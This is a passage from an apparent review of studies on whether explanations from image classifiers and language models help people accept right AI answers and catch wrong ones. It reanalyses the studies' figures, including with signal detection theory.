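| Overall accuracy | 54.55 | 64.58 |

The overall gain of 10 points is slightly overstated. Both groups did worse on wrong answers, which made up 53% of the answers the first group judged and 50% of those the second group judged. If right and wrong answers had been evenly split for both groups, the gain would have been about 8 points. The study also had no group without explanations, so we can't tell whether either display is better than none.

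The gain also depends on how often the system is wrong. About half of the answers in the study were wrong, but on ordinary test photographs of these birds the system gets 11.4% wrong, or 114 in 1,000. If people behaved as they did in the study, those who saw only the predicted species would reject 25 of the 114 wrong answers and 80 of the 886 right ones. Those who saw the rival species would reject 56 wrong answers and 179 right ones. In both groups, only about 24% of the rejected answers would be wrong.

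With the rival pictures, people would therefore catch 31 more errors but also reject 99 more right answers. That could be worthwhile if an expert can quickly check the rejected answers. Without an expert, accuracy would fall from 83% to 76%, and someone who accepted every answer would score 89%. These figures are only illustrations, because real users might be less suspicious of a system that is rarely wrong.

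### Better judgement or more doubt

People who saw the rival species accepted fewer correct and incorrect answers, so some of the 27-point rise in rejected errors probably came from general doubt. The size of that share depends on which answers people doubt.

If the extra doubt were random, people would reject the same share of right and wrong answers among those they used to accept. To lower their acceptance of right answers from 91% to 80%, they would have to reject about 12% of them. Rejecting the same share of the wrong answers they used to accept would raise their rejection of wrong answers from 22% to 32%. The other 17 points of the increase would come from better judgement.

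But a cautious person would probably reject the least convincing answers first, and these are more often wrong. Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, assumes that people accept any answer that seems convincing enough to pass some threshold. How convincing the right answers seem follows one bell curve, and how convincing the wrong ones seem follows another that overlaps it. The distance between the two curves measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones:

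discrimination = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A stricter threshold changes both shares but not the discrimination. On this model, a stricter threshold alone would have raised the rejection of wrong answers from 22% to about 40%, leaving only 9 of the 27 points to come from better judgement. Discrimination rose from 0.58 to 0.82, so the rival pictures seem to have both made people more doubtful and helped them judge.

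The same calculation is less favourable to the marked patches in the 2022 study. CHM-Corr's users had a discrimination of about 1.17 with or without the marks, and EMD-Corr's had 1.04 with them and 1.09 without. The marks may have made people more doubtful without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. These results depend on the bell-curve assumption and use group averages. If the extra doubt was random, the marks did improve judgement. A plain warning that the system is often wrong might also make people more doubtful, but neither study tested one.

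The errors in the PCNN study may also have been unusually hard to catch, because they were the ones left after re-ranking. The comparator had already compared each photograph with pictures of the rival species, and the wrong species had still come first. This suggests that people were probably looking at the same kind of evidence that had already failed in these cases. They might catch more of the original classifier's errors, though the comparator corrects some of those without human help.

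People rejected about half of the remaining errors, so they don't make all the same mistakes as the system. But they find some of the same birds hard to tell apart. In the 2022 study, people using kNN accepted "western gull" as the label for a California gull 21 times.

### When neighbours change what people see

A person who can recognise what is in a photograph can check a classifier independently. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (*Won't you see my neighbor?*, 2022) found that an explanation can weaken that check. They asked 149 people whether photographs were about baseball, and whether a classifier would label them correctly. After a first round without help, one group also saw the four images that the classifier's features placed closest to each photograph. These neighbours did not affect the classifier's answer.

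By the last round, people who saw the neighbours correctly predicted the classifier's label for an average of 14.3 of 20 photographs, compared with 12.8 for people who didn't see them. The difference was statistically significant, but the classifier was right on 14 of the 20, so someone who always expected it to be right would have scored 14.

The neighbours also made people worse at recognising baseball. Their own labels were 98.9% correct in the first round but only about 93% once they saw the neighbours, while the other group stayed at about 98% throughout. For one photograph, only 56% of the people who saw neighbours gave the right label, compared with 99% of those who did not. Glasgow and colleagues had chosen many photographs whose neighbours belonged to the other category, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. Still, people who might have caught the classifier's mistake were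 now making the same mistake. Asking people for their own answer before showing them the explanation might reduce this effect.

### Human tests of prototypes

The best-known human test of prototype networks is HIVE (Kim et al., 2022), which included ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Participants tended to trust the explanations even when the prediction was wrong, and the explanations did not help them enough to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

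Davoodi and colleagues criticise parts of HIVE's design. It asked people to rate similarity on a fine scale, which different people may use differently, and it hid the scores that the network gave to its prototypes. It also drew boxes around prototypes, which can include parts of the bird that the network barely used. Their own study replaced the ratings with simpler choices and outlined the matching areas more closely. They tested six prototype networks on birds, cars and a set of cats and dogs, with participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, and asked three questions:

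- Does the prototype show a part that identifies the subject? People said yes for 95% of the prototypes from TesNet, 66% of those from ProtoPNet and 52% of those from SPARROW, a variant of ProtoPNet.
- Does the matched part of the new photograph show the same thing? TesNet did best at 43%, followed by ProtoPNet at 40%. The other four scored between 32% and 37%.
- Which class did the network choose? People who saw the ten strongest matches answered correctly for 96% of ProtoPNet's decisions, but only 49% of ProtoPool's.

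The third result shows that people could usually follow how ProtoPNet's matches led to its answer, but it doesn't show that they could judge whether the answer was right. The display gave a class number and a relative score for each match, so people could have worked out the network's choice without looking at the pictures. Davoodi and colleagues also left out every decision that the ten strongest prototypes could not reproduce, which excluded 88% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds.

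The second result suggests why prototypes may be poor at warning people of errors. Almost all of these networks classified at least 70% of photographs correctly, but people found most of the matches unconvincing, so many right answers must have come with an unconvincing match. Someone who rejected an answer whenever the patches looked different would reject many right answers. Davoodi and colleagues did not compare the matches behind right and wrong answers, so the matches behind wrong answers may look worse.

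### Explanations in words

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested written explanations on a different task. They showed 28 people GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict what it would say, right or wrong, to an altered version of the question. People made this prediction first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

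With the explanations, people's average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Sometimes an explanation led people to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. For instance, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and one participant took this to mean that it would call police work dangerous.

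Language models gained much more on the same task, about 15 points for a strong model and 31 for a weaker one. The models could decline to guess, so part of their gain may come from guessing more often once they had the explanations. Even so, the difference is a reason for caution about Mayne and colleagues' finding that explanations helped language models predict one another, because people may benefit less.

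In a small study by Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations also raised confidence without raising accuracy. They gave 27 students visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. The students chose an answer, saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either in words or as a heat map. They could change their choice each time.

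Seeing the AI's answer raised the students' accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%, and after they saw the explanation it was 48.8%. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the AI's answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation. When students had first disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, 33.67% of their answers were right both before and after they saw the explanation. The study had about 100 such cases, so it could have missed a modest effect.

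Cohen and colleagues got a much better result with logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They divided 80 students into four groups, and each student answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which got four of them wrong. The table gives the results as percentages. To correct an error, a student had to choose the right answer, not just reject the AI's.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Errors corrected | Overall accuracy |
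|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| Probabilities for each choice | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |

Greater doubt about the AI can't explain the improvement here, because students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were also the only group more accurate than the AI, which got 60% of the answers right. The evidence is limited because each group had 20 students and the AI gave only four wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for errors corrected and overall accuracy, so one set is probably a copying mistake.

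The form of the explanations may have helped. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every answer choice, so the students could compare the alternatives, as PCNN's users could compare species. An LSAT question also contains everything a reader needs to check the argument, which is when Fok and Weld expect explanations to help. The visual puzzles contain all the necessary information too, but Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations are harder to check against a pattern of shapes. In a separate test with 100 students and similar puzzles, those who saw verbal explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, though the differences among the groups were not statistically significant.
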